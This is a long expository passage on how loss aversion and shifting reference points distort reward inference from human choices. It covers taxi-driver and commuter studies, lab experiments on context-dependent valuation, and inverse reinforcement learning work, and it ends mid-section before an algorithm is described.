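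*Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (Farber, 2014) uses far more data, covering every trip in every New York cab from 2009 to 2013. Drivers tended to work more when earnings rose, whether or not they could have predicted the rise. Farber also estimated that only about an eighth of the variation in daily earnings was unexpected. If drivers' expectations set their income targets, those targets can affect behaviour only in response to that eighth. Elasticities varied widely between drivers but were rarely far below zero. New drivers with low elasticities were more likely to quit, and those who stayed soon learned to work more when earnings were higher. This fits the original finding that inexperienced drivers had the most negative elasticities. It also means that a reward inferred from a driver's first months may not describe her a year later.

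Other evidence supports a different form of income target. In *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, Thakral and Tô (2021) examined whether the timing of earnings within a shift affects when drivers stop. If drivers had a target fixed at the start of the day, only their total earnings would matter. They found that drivers were more likely to stop after earning more, but that the effect was strong for recent earnings and progressively weaker for earlier ones. In their model, the reference point adjusts to unexpected earnings after a delay, so by the evening a driver has got used to a lucrative morning but not to a lucrative last hour.

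This could explain why Farber found little sign of targets in daily hours. If drivers' targets adjust to most surprises before they decide to stop, an ordinary reward for money and leisure may predict a day's hours fairly well and still mispredict which drivers stop after an unusually good fare. But Thakral and Tô estimated the speed of adjustment from the same stopping decisions it is meant to explain. Farber's data are strong evidence against a fixed daily target for most drivers, but much weaker evidence against a target that moves during the shift.

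### Four prices for an hour of travel

De Borger and Fosgerau put the commuter's four kinds of question to 2,131 Danish car drivers. Each driver described a recent trip, which served as the reference point, and then made eight choices, two of each kind, between imaginary trips that differed only in time and cost. The same time differences appeared in all four kinds of question, and the prices varied at random. From 16,559 answers, De Borger and Fosgerau estimated the median value of an hour in kroner, each worth about 13 euro cents:

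| Choice | Value of an hour (kroner) |
|---|---|
| Pay for a faster trip | 8.7 |
| Save time or save money | 14.6 |
| Lose time or lose money | 24.9 |
| Accept money for a slower trip | 38.4 |

A learner that had seen only the first kind of choice would expect drivers to accept a slower trip for 8.7 kroner an hour, less than a quarter of what they wanted. The reference-dependent model does much better. It implies that the first and last values, multiplied together, equal the product of the two in the middle. The first three values therefore predict the fourth:

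14.6 × 24.9 / 8.7 = 41.8 kroner

That is within 9% of the estimate. De Borger and Fosgerau formally tested the restriction by comparing a model that imposed it with one that gave each kind of question its own value. The second model's log-likelihood was only 0.5 higher, so they could not reject the restriction. Among real-world studies, this one comes close to showing that adding a reference point helps values transfer, although its "settings" were four kinds of question in one interview.

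The survey cannot determine the value of an hour without reference-point effects, because that value depends on how people weigh gains. If they underweight gains as much as they overweight losses, as De Borger and Fosgerau assumed, the estimates imply that a loss outweighs an equal gain by a factor of 2.7 for time and 1.6 for money, and that an hour is worth about 18.6 kroner. If they give gains full weight, an hour is worth 14.6 kroner. A transport ministry using the higher figure would value the time saved by a new road 27% more than one using the lower figure.

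The estimates do not transfer well between short and long delays either. De Borger and Fosgerau found that sensitivity diminishes faster for money than for time, and allowing for this improved the fit far more than the restriction had worsened it. With their estimated curvature, doubling the minutes at stake raises the price of each minute by about 35%. A value of time measured from five-minute savings would therefore underestimate what drivers will pay to save twenty minutes.

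None of these drivers spent any money or time. De Borger and Fosgerau defend hypothetical choices because drivers often face similar ones, but they also cite Small and colleagues, who found substantially higher values of time in real choices than in hypothetical ones. A model that accounts for the reference point within a survey may therefore still give the wrong price for a toll road. Each driver also saw one question in which one trip was both faster and cheaper, and how often people chose the worse trip depended on the reference point, as the model predicts.

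### Options learned in pairs

Nobody knows what an hour is worth to a cab driver or a motorist, so it is hard to prove that an inferred value is wrong. In the laboratory, experimenters can set the payoffs themselves. Stefano Palminteri's group in Paris has done this for years, in experiments where people first learn about options in separate pairs and then choose between options from different pairs.

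*Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* (Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which 60 people learned about four pairs of abstract symbols by trial and error. In one pair, the better symbol paid €1 on 75% of trials and the worse one on 25%. A second pair had the same odds but paid only 10 cents. In the other two pairs, the symbols cost people €1 or 10 cents, and the better one did so less often. Participants then chose between the symbols in every possible pairing, without feedback. They picked the better 10-cent symbol, worth 7.5 cents on average, in 71% of the choices in which it appeared, and the worse €1 symbol, worth 25 cents, in 41%. They also picked the 10-cent symbol more often when choosing directly between the two.

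The best of the models tested combines two ways of scoring an outcome. The absolute score is the amount in euros. The relative score is 1 for the better of the two possible outcomes in a pair and 0 for the worse, so winning 10 cents scores as much as winning €1, and losing nothing scores as much as either. A weight ω mixes them:

r = ω · (relative score) + (1 − ω) · (absolute score)

The better 10-cent symbol is then worth 0.75ω + 0.075(1 − ω), while the worse €1 symbol is worth 0.25 for every ω. The 10-cent symbol is therefore worth more when ω exceeds 0.26. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, refitted these data with a model that is mathematically equivalent in this experiment, and their average estimate of ω was 0.55.

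In a larger experiment, reported in *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD*, Anlló, Bavard and colleagues (2023) tested 561 people in 11 countries, from Argentina to Japan. Options in some pairs gave 10 points or nothing, and options in others gave 1 point or nothing. The better option in each pair again had a 75% chance of giving points, and the other had a 25% chance. During learning, participants chose the better option about 80% of the time in both kinds of pair. A standard learner that assumes people are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 would infer a reward difference of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, in each, though the true differences were 5 points and half a point. It also couldn't compare options from different pairs, because choices within a pair reveal only the difference between its two rewards.

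Participants then chose between an option worth 2.5 points on average, which had been the worse of its pair, and one worth 0.75 points, which had been the better of its pair. Only 33% of choices were correct, and accuracy was below chance in every country. When Anlló and colleagues described the same two options as lotteries with stated odds and prizes, the same people chose correctly about 60% of the time. Dislike of risk therefore cannot explain the errors. A reward fitted to what people learned from experience would also fail to predict what they chose from a description.

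Conditions that help people learn can make the later errors worse. In an earlier experiment by Bavard's group with 800 people, 42% of choices between the corresponding two options were correct. Molinaro and Collins found that relative scoring had more weight for participants who saw the outcomes of both options on every trial, and for those who finished one pair before starting the next. Both conditions make it easier to see which option in a pair is better, so participants have less need to remember how much each one pays.

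#### What people are scoring

The choices show that the original pair matters, but researchers disagree about why. In range normalisation, people rescale each outcome between the worst and best available in its context:

relative score = (r − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

In *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, Bavard and Palminteri (2023) varied the number of options and the range of payoffs. They found that rescaling each outcome between the lowest and highest on offer explained people's choices better than dividing it by the sum of the outcomes on offer.

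Molinaro and Collins proposed that people instead enjoy reaching a goal, which in these tasks is picking the best option available. Their experiment included two options that each paid about 50 points, in contexts where payoffs ranged from 14 to 86. One appeared mostly beside a worse option and the other mostly beside a better one. Range normalisation gives both the same score, but when participants chose directly between them, 76% of choices went to the one that had usually been the better of its pair. Participants also rated it at 56 points on average and the other at 39. A second sample of 55 people showed the same preference. Range normalisation could still explain the result if people treated each pair as a separate context, so Molinaro and Collins ran another version that kept the unavailable options and their payoffs on the screen.

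The most recent challenge dispenses with relative scoring altogether. Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, suggest that people learn the true payoffs but also tend to repeat whatever they have chosen before in the same context. Each choice increases a repetition bias for the chosen option and reduces it for the others. The probability of choosing option a is then proportional to

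exp(β · [Q(a) + bias(a)])

where Q is the learned payoff. A Boltzmann-rational learner would mistake the whole sum in the brackets for the reward.

Wagner and colleagues tested the idea on nine new tasks with 351 people and on six older datasets. Two options each paid out 70% of the time, but one was paired with a clearly worse alternative and the other with a closer one. People found the first easier to identify as the better option in its pair, chose it more often while learning, and preferred it in 73% of first choices between the two. In another version, participants saw the pair with the closer alternative 50 times and the other pair 30 times. The preference reversed, and 29% chose the option that had been paired with the clearly worse alternative. That version also narrowed the gap in the easier pair, which should have weakened the preference without reversing it. Across all 15 datasets,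 the repetition model fitted better than the alternatives, including range normalisation and the goal account.

Repetition is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos (2025), in *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative*, asked people to learn and report the values of three options before choosing among them, and the reports already depended on the context. In the experiments by Wagner and colleagues, people also gave higher ratings to options they had chosen more often, so a habit of choosing something may change what people think it is worth.

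These accounts imply different corrections for a system that infers rewards from choices. If people are only repeating earlier choices, the reward is the true payoff and the bias lies in how they choose, so removing the bias would give values that hold in other settings. If winning within a pair is satisfying in itself, some of what looks like error may be part of the reward.

The strength of the effect depends on what people think they will need, whatever the mechanism. In *Human value learning and representation reflect rational adaptation to task demands* (Juechems, Altun and colleagues, 2022), fewer than 50 people learned the market prices of antiques and cars in fixed pairs, in two rounds. After the first round, one group advised a manufacturer only on the pairs they had studied, while the other also had to compare items from different pairs. Both groups then learned a second set of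 prices in the same way. In a surprise test on every combination, the group that had learned to expect comparisons between pairs was more accurate, by somewhere between 3 and 20 percentage points. The other group tended to prefer an item worth about 280, which had been the more expensive one in its pair, to items worth 300 and 320 that had been the cheaper ones in their pairs.

A learner therefore cannot estimate ω once and apply it in every setting. People seem to store a value in a form that transfers better when they expect to use it in new situations, and may not do so when they have only faced the same few choices.

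### A reward fitted to balloon pumps

None of these experiments used inverse reinforcement learning. Liu, Wu and Liu (2019), in *Modeling and Interpreting Real-world Human Risk Decision Making with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to 23 students in Beijing who played a standard psychological test of risk-taking. Each player pumps up a balloon on a screen and earns 10 points per pump. She can cash out at any time, but if the balloon bursts she loses everything that she has earned on it. The bursting point is equally likely to be any pump from 1 to 128, though players do not know this. The expected gain from pump number i is

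E(i) = (1290 − 20i) / (129 − i)

which stays positive up to pump 64. The students averaged 29 pumps, when the next one was still worth about 7 points.

Loss aversion could explain such caution, depending on the reference point. A player with 290 points who considers a thirtieth pump has a 98-in-99 chance of gaining 10 points and a 1-in-99 chance of losing 290. If she already regards the 290 points as hers, she stops when λ is above 980/290, or about 3.4. If her reference point is the zero points she had when she started the balloon, she doesn't count a burst as a loss, and λ has no effect. She may also stop early because she expects balloons to burst sooner than they do.

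Liu and colleagues assumed that the reward of each state was a weighted sum of eleven features, and did not model any of these explanations directly. One feature was the number of pumps so far, and another was how often the player had been at that point before. Six more recorded whether each of the last three balloons had burst or been cashed out at the same point, and the rest concerned where balloons had ended on average. They then split the students at the median number of pumps and fitted a reward to each group. The bolder group averaged 39 pumps, and its reward depended more on the current number of pumps. The cautious group averaged 18, and its reward depended more on whether the previous balloon had burst at that point and on where balloons usually ended.

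This reward is context-dependent because it scores the same balloon, with the same points at stake, differently depending on what happened to the previous balloon. A player who has just seen a balloon burst at pump 20 may want points as much as before but think another burst at 20 is more likely. Because the model doesn't allow beliefs to change, the fitting procedure can only attribute the change in her behaviour to the reward.

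Liu and colleagues fitted the model to half of the data and tested it on the other half. It predicted the bolder players better, with an average log-likelihood of −0.89 per test sequence against −1.40 for the cautious ones. But both halves came from the same game with the same payoffs and odds, so the study did not test transfer. One way to test it would be to tell the players the true odds and let them play again. If the last burst had affected their choices only by changing their beliefs about the odds, it should no longer affect them, but the fitted reward would still predict that it does.

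## Why treating loss aversion as random noise fails

A learner that does not model loss aversion can explain its effects in two ways. It can lower β, which treats them as random error, or it can change the reward. Suppose the courier, who values every dollar equally but counts losses double (λ = 2), is offered an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100. By her true reward, the bet is worth ½ × 150 − ½ × 100 = 25. To her, it feels like ½ × 150 − ½ × 2 × 100 = −25. If her β is 0.04, the probability that she accepts is

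1 / (1 + exp(0.04 × 25)) = 27%

If the learner is given her true reward and fits only β, every positive β predicts that she accepts the bet more than half the time, because the bet is worth +25. The closest prediction to her 27% acceptance rate is 50%, at β = 0. Random error can move her choices towards 50% but never past it, whereas loss aversion can make her choose the worse option more often than the better one.

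Her apparent β also depends on what she is choosing between. In each row of this table, the better option is worth $25 more by her true reward:

| Choice | How often she takes the better option | Best-fitting β |
|---|---|---|
| Gain $25 or nothing | 73% | 0.04 |
| Lose $25 or lose $50 | 88% | 0.08 |
| Take or refuse the bet | 27% | 0 |

If the data contain equal numbers of all three choices, the best single β is 0.021, which predicts 63% in every row. The learner then underestimates how reliably she takes free money and still predicts that she will accept most of the bets.

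If a person chose by the Boltzmann-rational formula, a wrong β would only rescale their inferred reward, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Rescaling changes gains and losses by the same factor, so it cannot undo loss aversion, which magnifies only losses.

### More choices make the learner more confident

When the reward is free to vary, the learner can fit the 27% exactly by inferring that each lost dollar lowers the courier's true reward by two points. Suppose it fixes β at 0.04 and initially assigns equal probability to a reduction of one point per dollar, which is correct, and a reduction of two. Each refusal is 2.7 times as probable under the two-point hypothesis, and each acceptance is 2.7 times as probable under the one-point hypothesis. After ten bets with seven refusals, the odds are 55 to 1 in favour of the wrong hypothesis.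 After 100 bets with 73 refusals, they are about 10²⁰ to 1. This agrees with the theorem of Pukdee and colleagues that more data only brings the fit nearer to the closest model available.

The wrong theory predicts her decisions about single bets perfectly but, as with the toll, fails when amounts are combined. She would gladly accept 100 bets offered as a package and settled in one payment, because she would gain $2,500 on average, with less than a 2% chance of losing anything. But a learner that adds up 100 values of −25 predicts that she will refuse.

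Two recent papers describe the same problem in comparisons collected from raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that neural networks often tolerate a lot of random mislabelling, but systematic mislabelling pushes them in a direction that ordinary training does not correct. *BA-DPO* (2026) proves that a reward can absorb the part of a bias that all raters share, but not the differences between raters. If half the raters had a λ of 1.5 and half a λ of 2.5, the reward could absorb the effect of the average, and only the disagreement between the two groups would look like noise.

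*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that a Bradley-Terry fit can rank responses wrongly even with unlimited data and a correct majority on every pair. In its example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Raters usually pick the better response in each pair, but they notice the difference between the second and third far more easily than the differences in the other pairs. The fit then puts the second response above the first. The paper is about limited attention, but it includes a test that is useful here. A single reward can fit a set of comparisons exactly if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every cycle of options.

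Xing's three responses fail this test, so an analyst could discover that something was wrong. The courier passes it because her log odds add up to zero: −1 for the bet over nothing, −1 for nothing over a sure $25, and +2 for the sure $25 over the bet. As long as her reference point stays fixed, no test of fit will reveal her loss aversion.

### Biased people in random worlds

Chan, Critch and Dragan measured how much damage a wrong planner does in *Human irrationality*. They used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward. Their starting point was the Bellman equation, which a rational planner can use to work out the value V of each state, meaning the total reward it can expect from there on:

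V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)]

The sum runs over the states s′ that action a might lead to. Each bias changes one part of the equation. A short-sighted person has a lower γ, for example, and an optimist exaggerates the probability of good outcomes. For loss aversion, Chan and colleagues replaced the reward r with

f(r) = log(1 + r)  if r ≥ 0

f(r) = −λ · log(1 + |r|)  if r < 0

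With λ = 2, a gain of 10 feels like 2.4 and a loss of 10 like −4.8. The reference point is always zero. The logarithm also produces diminishing sensitivity, so this person is biased even when λ is 1. For instance, she prefers a sure 3 to an even chance of 10 or nothing. The simulations therefore do not isolate the effect of loss aversion.

The experiment used 20 randomly generated worlds, each with ten states and two actions per state. Three states had unknown rewards with four possible values each, giving 64 candidate reward functions. The learner observed up to 30 steps of behaviour and calculated each candidate's exact probability, so approximation errors could not affect the results. Its score was minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward. Treating all 64 candidates as equally likely scores 4.16, so a learner that scored higher would have done better to ignore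 the behaviour.

Learners that wrongly assumed Boltzmann-rational choice could do worse than this prior. Chan and colleagues illustrate why with a person who looks at most four steps ahead. She walks to the nearer of two rewards because she cannot see the other, and the learner infers that the nearer reward can't be much smaller than the distant one. The courier's ten bets mislead the learner in the same way, reducing the probability of her true reward from 50% to under 2%.

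Part of the damage may come from the learner's assumed β. Chan and colleagues fixed it at 10 instead of fitting it, and a high β makes the learner treat every biased choice as strong evidence. They also report the result for biased people in general, not loss aversion in particular, and their follow-up in a driving simulator tested only short-sightedness.

#### Why loss aversion never helped

Chan and colleagues also found that biased behaviour can be more informative than rational behaviour if the learner models the bias correctly. In the driving simulator, drivers who planned seven steps ahead always merged between the same two cars, however much they cared about speed. Those who planned only three or five steps ahead drove off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which revealed their preference. In the random worlds, every kind of irrationality they tested improved inference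 at some strength, except for the prospect-theory planner, which never did better than the rational one.

They do not explain the exception, but the equation suggests a reason. The other changes affect how a person handles chance, time or error, so her behaviour can reveal features of the reward that a rational person's would not. Random error, for example, reveals the size of a preference. If one action gives a positive reward and the other gives none, a rational person always takes the first, however small the reward, while a Boltzmann-rational person takes it more often the larger the reward is. The loss-averse planner also always takes it, because she maximises f(r) perfectly, as the courier did, and f(r) is still higher for any positive reward than for zero.

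A loss-averse person's choice can sometimes reveal more than a rational person's. Suppose the learner wants to know whether losing a certain parcel would cost the courier $50 or $100, and the courier makes no random errors. She is offered an even chance of winning $150 or losing the parcel. A rational courier would accept at either cost, but one with λ = 2 would accept at $50 and refuse at $100, so her choice reveals the cost. If the possible costs are $100 and $200 instead, the rational courier's choice reveals the cost, while the loss-averse courier refuses either way. Loss aversion changes the cost at which people start refusing a gamble, and there is no reason to expect the new threshold to be more revealing than the old one over many random worlds.

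The logarithm and extreme values of λ probably reduce the information further. A person with a very high λ thinks only about avoiding losses, so we can learn little from her behaviour about which gains she prefers, while one with a λ near zero treats all losses alike. The logarithm makes rewards of 1 and 4 feel like 0.7 and 1.6, so different rewards are more likely to lead to the same behaviour. Chan and colleagues' second test, on a small grid of ice and holes, gave similar results, but it could not show whether loss aversion helps to reveal the size of losses, because the only loss was a 10-point penalty for falling and the learner already had that figure.

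### Whether small errors stay small

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so it matters how quickly the inferred reward becomes less accurate as the model gets worse. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging and one encouraging theorem about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

The discouraging theorem covers tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as turning a dial. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, one can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. Suppose the learner sees someone turn a dial all the way to 1 and infers that she likes high settings. She might instead like settings near 0 but have a strange attraction to a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that it hardly changes her overall behaviour,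 but it contains the only action the learner saw. Hong and colleagues consider such people contrived, because the proof places each quirk exactly where the observed actions are.

The encouraging theorem limits the average squared error in the inferred reward parameters:

average squared error ≤ (2 / c) · D

Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's behaviour and what the model predicts for her true reward, averaged over the states she visits. If the model improves, D and the limit on the error both shrink. The number c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. If the logarithm of any action's probability is plotted against an unknown reward, the curve must bend downwards everywhere by at least an amount set by c, both for the real person and for the assumed model.

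Hong and colleagues worked out D for short-sighted people and for people with false beliefs about how the world responds to their actions. Their upper bound on D for false beliefs grows with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 2,500 in their grid worlds, where γ is 0.98, so the guarantee can be very loose. But the errors in their simulations grew less than proportionally with D. They also collected demonstrations from ten people playing a Lunar Lander game, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. The inferred reward improved steadily as the model came closer to how these people played. None of these tests involved loss aversion.

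#### Does the condition hold for loss aversion?

A simple case shows that it does not. Suppose the courier can take or refuse an outcome with an unknown reward, and β is 1. With λ = 2, the logarithm of the probability that she refuses is:

| True reward of the outcome | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability of refusing | −0.598 | −0.693 | −0.744 |

The middle value is below the average of the outer two, which is −0.671, whereas on a curve that bends downwards it would be above. The curve therefore bends upwards at the reference point. This happens for any λ above 1, because the curve falls steeply while the outcome is a loss and abruptly flattens once it becomes a gain. Prospect theory's diminishing sensitivity breaks the condition close to zero even without loss aversion.

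Hong and colleagues state the condition informally, saying that as a reward rises, an action that has become less attractive must not become more attractive again. The courier satisfies this version because she is always less likely to refuse a better outcome, but it is too weak to show that the theorem applies to her.

Inference may still go well without the guarantee, and the condition can still hold if every outcome the learner considers is clearly a gain or clearly a loss. But even with the guarantee, the limit is useful only if D is small. For the $150 bet, a learner with the true reward and β = 0.04 predicts that the courier accepts 73% of the time, when she actually accepts 27%. The divergence is 0.46, compared with 0.11 for a learner that predicts 50%. The limit also applies to error in the reward's parameters, not to error in the resulting decisions. A small parameter error can reverse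 a decision when gains and losses nearly cancel, as in the courier's job with the toll.

### A separate β for each kind of feedback

If a bias affects some kinds of evidence more than others, a learner could at least trust the affected kinds less. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested this with demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, in which a person halts a robot partway along its route. They fitted β to the feedback people gave when pursuing a known reward, then used that β to infer unknown rewards from the same kind of feedback.

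In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations on a grid of coloured squares, fitting β gave better results than setting it to 1 for people who were short-sighted or who cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience. When a simulated person had both biases, the learner with β = 1 lost 37% of the reward it could have gained over acting at random. Fitting β reduced the loss to 11%, and knowing the exact biases reduced it to 5%. Fitting β did not help for optimists. In a study of seven people, fitting β also gave better results for demonstrations, which people gave using deliberately slippery controls, but it made little difference for comparisons, which they answered almost perfectly. Ghosal and colleagues did not test loss aversion.

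The table of the courier's choices suggests what would happen if they had. Calibrating on bets like hers would give β = 0, so the learner would learn nothing from her bets but would no longer be misled by them. Calibrating on sure gains would give 0.04, and a learner that used this figure to interpret her bets would falsely conclude that losses are twice as bad for her as equal gains are good. The right calibration depends on whether a choice mixes gains with losses, which a comparison or a demonstration may or may not do. To sort choices this way, the learner would need to know her reference point.

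Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. The probability of a mistaken choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. At β = 0.04, the courier's true reward gives each refusal of the bet a probability of 27%, but at β = 0.4 it gives about 1 in 22,000, so a single refusal would almost rule out that reward. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports similar results on grid worlds. When data were scarce, its method worked best if it was set to assume that people were less rational than they were. A low β slows down the courier's learner but does not change which reward it favours. At β = 0.01, it would need about four times as many typical bets as at β = 0.04 to reach odds of 55 to 1 against the rival theory that she wanted to lose money. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*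 (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) applies a more selective approach to language models, lowering β only for judgments that seem biased.

### Simulated people who follow prospect theory

Two small studies have tested standard learners on simulated people with loss aversion. The earlier is a student project, Ikiz's *Effect of Risk Related Cognitive Biases in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), set in a small grid world with rewards and punishments. Each simulated person was a compromise between a system that valued the rewards accurately and one that valued them according to prospect theory. Overruling the second system took mental effort. A learner that assumed Boltzmann-rational choice observed 200 of these people's routes and learned to produce similar ones, but it couldn't separate the motives behind them. The effort of overruling the second system caused the largest gap between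 the learner and the simulated people, so it's hard to tell from the results how much loss aversion contributed.

Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide a clearer comparison in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*. Their simulated users judged how a robot should move among pedestrians, where collisions are rare but serious. The true reward was a weighted sum of five features, including progress towards the goal, distance from pedestrians and number of collisions. Some users maximised expected reward. Others followed prospect theory, either with a λ of 2.25 and the probability weighting that Tversky and Kahneman estimated, or with a λ of 3 and stronger weighting. The study compared two learners, one that assumed expected utility and one that estimated the reward weights and prospect-theory parameters together.

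When users followed prospect theory, the second learner chose steadily better actions as it saw more comparisons, while the first remained clearly worse. The first learner could adjust only five weights, so it couldn't treat the same feature differently in gains and losses or give rare collisions extra weight. When users maximised expected reward, the first learner did better, because the second had to use data to estimate parameters it didn't need.

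This is the most direct evidence so far that extra data does not correct a learner that ignores prospect theory. However, Tung and colleagues changed loss aversion, curvature and probability weighting together, so how much loss aversion contributed is unknown. They also judged each learner against the action the simulated user would have chosen, so a learner scored well for reproducing the user's loss aversion, whether or not the resulting action was best by the five true weights. And the successful learner used the same family of formulas that generated the users' choices, an advantage nobody would have with real pedestrians.

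## Estimating the reference point together with the reward

The more successful learner in the study by Tung and colleagues estimated the reward and λ from the same choices. This works only if no other combination of reward, λ and reference point would have led to those choices. Usually many other combinations would have led to them, unless someone designs the options people choose between to rule those combinations out.

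### What choices can reveal

Suppose the courier can work in the hills, the park or the town, which are worth 0, 2 and 3 points a day to her. Her λ is 2 and β is 1, but the learner doesn't know λ or the rewards. The courier compares each area's reward with that of her usual area. If she usually works in the park, the town is a gain of 1 and the hills are a loss of 2, which her λ doubles to 4. The learner can work out these scores, +1 and −4, from how often she picks each area.

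If all three areas were worth 10 points more to her, her reference point would also rise by 10 and she would make the same choices. So from choices within one context, we can infer only how far each outcome is from the reference point. For losses, even that distance is ambiguous, because a score of −4 could mean that the hills are 2 points worse than the park and λ is 2, or that they are 4 points worse and λ is 1.

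The learner can resolve this second ambiguity if her usual area changes while the areas themselves stay the same:

| Usual area | Score of the hills | Score of the park | Score of the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hills | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Park | −4 | 0 | 1 |
| Town | −6 | −2 | 0 |

The hills and the park are 2 points apart when she starts from the hills and 4 points apart when she starts from the park, so λ must be 2. Every gap in the bottom row is twice as large as in the top row, so a learner that saw only those two rows might conclude that β had doubled. The middle row rules this out, because only one of its two gaps has doubled.

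The same logic applies to gambles. In Lim's (2019) theory, the reference point is the safest option available, and people become more cautious as that option becomes safer. While the safest option stays the same, their choices fit ordinary expected utility, so an observer can detect the reference point only when it changes.

If the learner already knows how large the outcomes are, it can estimate λ while keeping the reference point fixed. *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* divides 10 by the loss at which a subject stops accepting bets on one list, divides 20 by the corresponding loss on the other, and averages the results. Someone who stops at losses of 5 and 10 has a λ of 2. The calculation assumes that every unit of money is worth the same and that the reference point is zero.

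Zero can be the wrong reference point even when nobody can lose money. In an example from *When a Gain Becomes a Loss*, a savings account pays no interest but offers a small chance of a large prize. A saver who takes 2% interest for granted would see earning nothing as a loss.

#### Finding an unknown reference point

A learner can find a reference point on a scale of money by offering the same small bet at many levels. Suppose the learner doesn't know what fee the courier expects for a job. It offers her a choice between a guaranteed fee and an even chance of $10 more or $10 less. If all three amounts are above what she expected, or all are below it, she is indifferent and takes the bet half the time. If the guaranteed fee is exactly what she expected, the bet is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 2 × 10 = −5, and with a β of 0.5 she takes it 8% of the time. Her reference point is the guaranteed fee at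 which she takes the bet least often.

The tenant who needs $1,000 for rent would produce the same dip at $1,000, because his reward function has a kink there. To tell the two apart, the learner has to change what the person expects and repeat the test. The dip will move if it comes from a reference point and stay where it is if it comes from the reward function. If the courier instead compares every bet with the certain fee beside it, she accepts 8% of the time at every level, so there is no dip. The test can also shift the reference point it is meant to measure, because someone who has seen fifty offers may start to expect roughly their average.

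Under Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, even a learner who knows the reference point can't tell from choices made from it whether a person values money for itself or cares only about gains and losses. In the earlier example, money had its ordinary value, and on top of that gains counted once and losses twice, so gaining a dollar counted for 2 and losing one counted for 3. Someone who cares only about gains and losses, with a λ of 1.5 and twice the β, makes the same choices from any given reference point. The two people differ when they plan ahead without uncertainty. A person who gets exactly what she planned feels neither a gain nor a loss, so only the one who also values money for itself has a reason to plan for the larger sum.

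Each unknown therefore needs its own kind of evidence:

| Quantity | What to vary | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in reward | The options, all of them gains | Reference point |
| λ | The status quo, with at least one option on each side of it | Outcomes and β |
| Probability weighting | The odds | Outcomes and reference point |
| Reference point | The level of a small bet, then the status quo | Size and odds of the bet |
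| Whether expectations or ownership set it | The chance of being able to swap an item | Who owns the item |
| How fast it moves | The time since the status quo changed | Old and new status quo |

The first row assumes that the gain-loss function is linear. If it is curved, the learner also has to find out whether the curvature moves with the reference point or is part of the reward. Baillon and colleagues separated people's reference-point rules from the other unknowns by fitting a model that includes the main reference-dependent theories as special cases. But their participants chose among sums of money, so the researchers didn't have to infer what the participants were trying to get.

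### A gain-loss function inside reinforcement learning

Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, brought prospect theory into tasks with many steps. They started from Q-learning, a standard method in which Q(s, a) is a running estimate of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step, the method compares what happened with that estimate. The difference is the temporal difference:

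y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

It is positive when things turn out better than expected. Ordinary Q-learning adds a fraction α of y to the old estimate. Ratliff and Mazumdar first apply the gain-loss function:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · v(y)

Beggs's commuter followed the same kind of rule, so her estimate for the motorway settled at 33.3 minutes instead of 28. Ratliff and Mazumdar apply v to the temporal difference because learning converges poorly when v is applied directly to the reward.

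In this model, loss aversion affects behaviour only if outcomes are uncertain. When nothing is random, the estimates eventually become exact, every temporal difference is zero and λ has no effect. The courier with the toll, by contrast, counted every payment as a loss even when she knew it was coming.

#### Making the gradient usable

The simulated person chooses according to the Boltzmann-rational formula, with Q as the expected reward. The learner fits the gain-loss function by maximum likelihood using gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each parameter slightly in the direction that improves the fit.

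For this, the learner needs to know how each Q changes when a parameter changes. In the motorway example, the expected time is

e = (16 + 12λ) / (0.8 + 0.2λ)

Raising λ from 2 to 2.1 increases e from 33.3 to 33.8 minutes and makes the motorway less attractive. So if the commuter uses the motorway less than the learner predicted, a higher λ will fit her choices better.

A larger task has no such simple formula. But once the estimates have settled, the average of v(y) is zero for every action, and it must stay at zero when a parameter θ changes. If φ is the rate at which Q changes with θ, this means that

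average of [∂v/∂θ + v′(y) · (γ · φ(s′, a*) − φ(s, a))] = 0

where a* is the best action in the next state. Ratliff and Mazumdar prove that, under certain conditions, a program can solve this equation for all states and actions by starting from a guess and improving it repeatedly.

Prospect theory's usual gain-loss function does not meet their conditions. With an exponent below 1, its slope becomes infinite at the reference point, so small changes near zero can have enormous effects on the gradient. They therefore shift the curve slightly:

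v(y) = k₊ · [(y + ε)^a − ε^a]  if y > 0

v(y) = −k₋ · [(ε − y)^b − ε^b]  if y ≤ 0

The weight k₊ applies to gains and k₋ to losses. If the exponents are equal, λ is k₋ divided by k₊. With k₊ = 1, an exponent of 0.88 and ε = 0.01, the slope just above zero is about 1.5 instead of infinite, while the value of a gain of 1 changes by less than 1%. The function still has the kink that represents loss aversion.

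The full algorithm has four steps:

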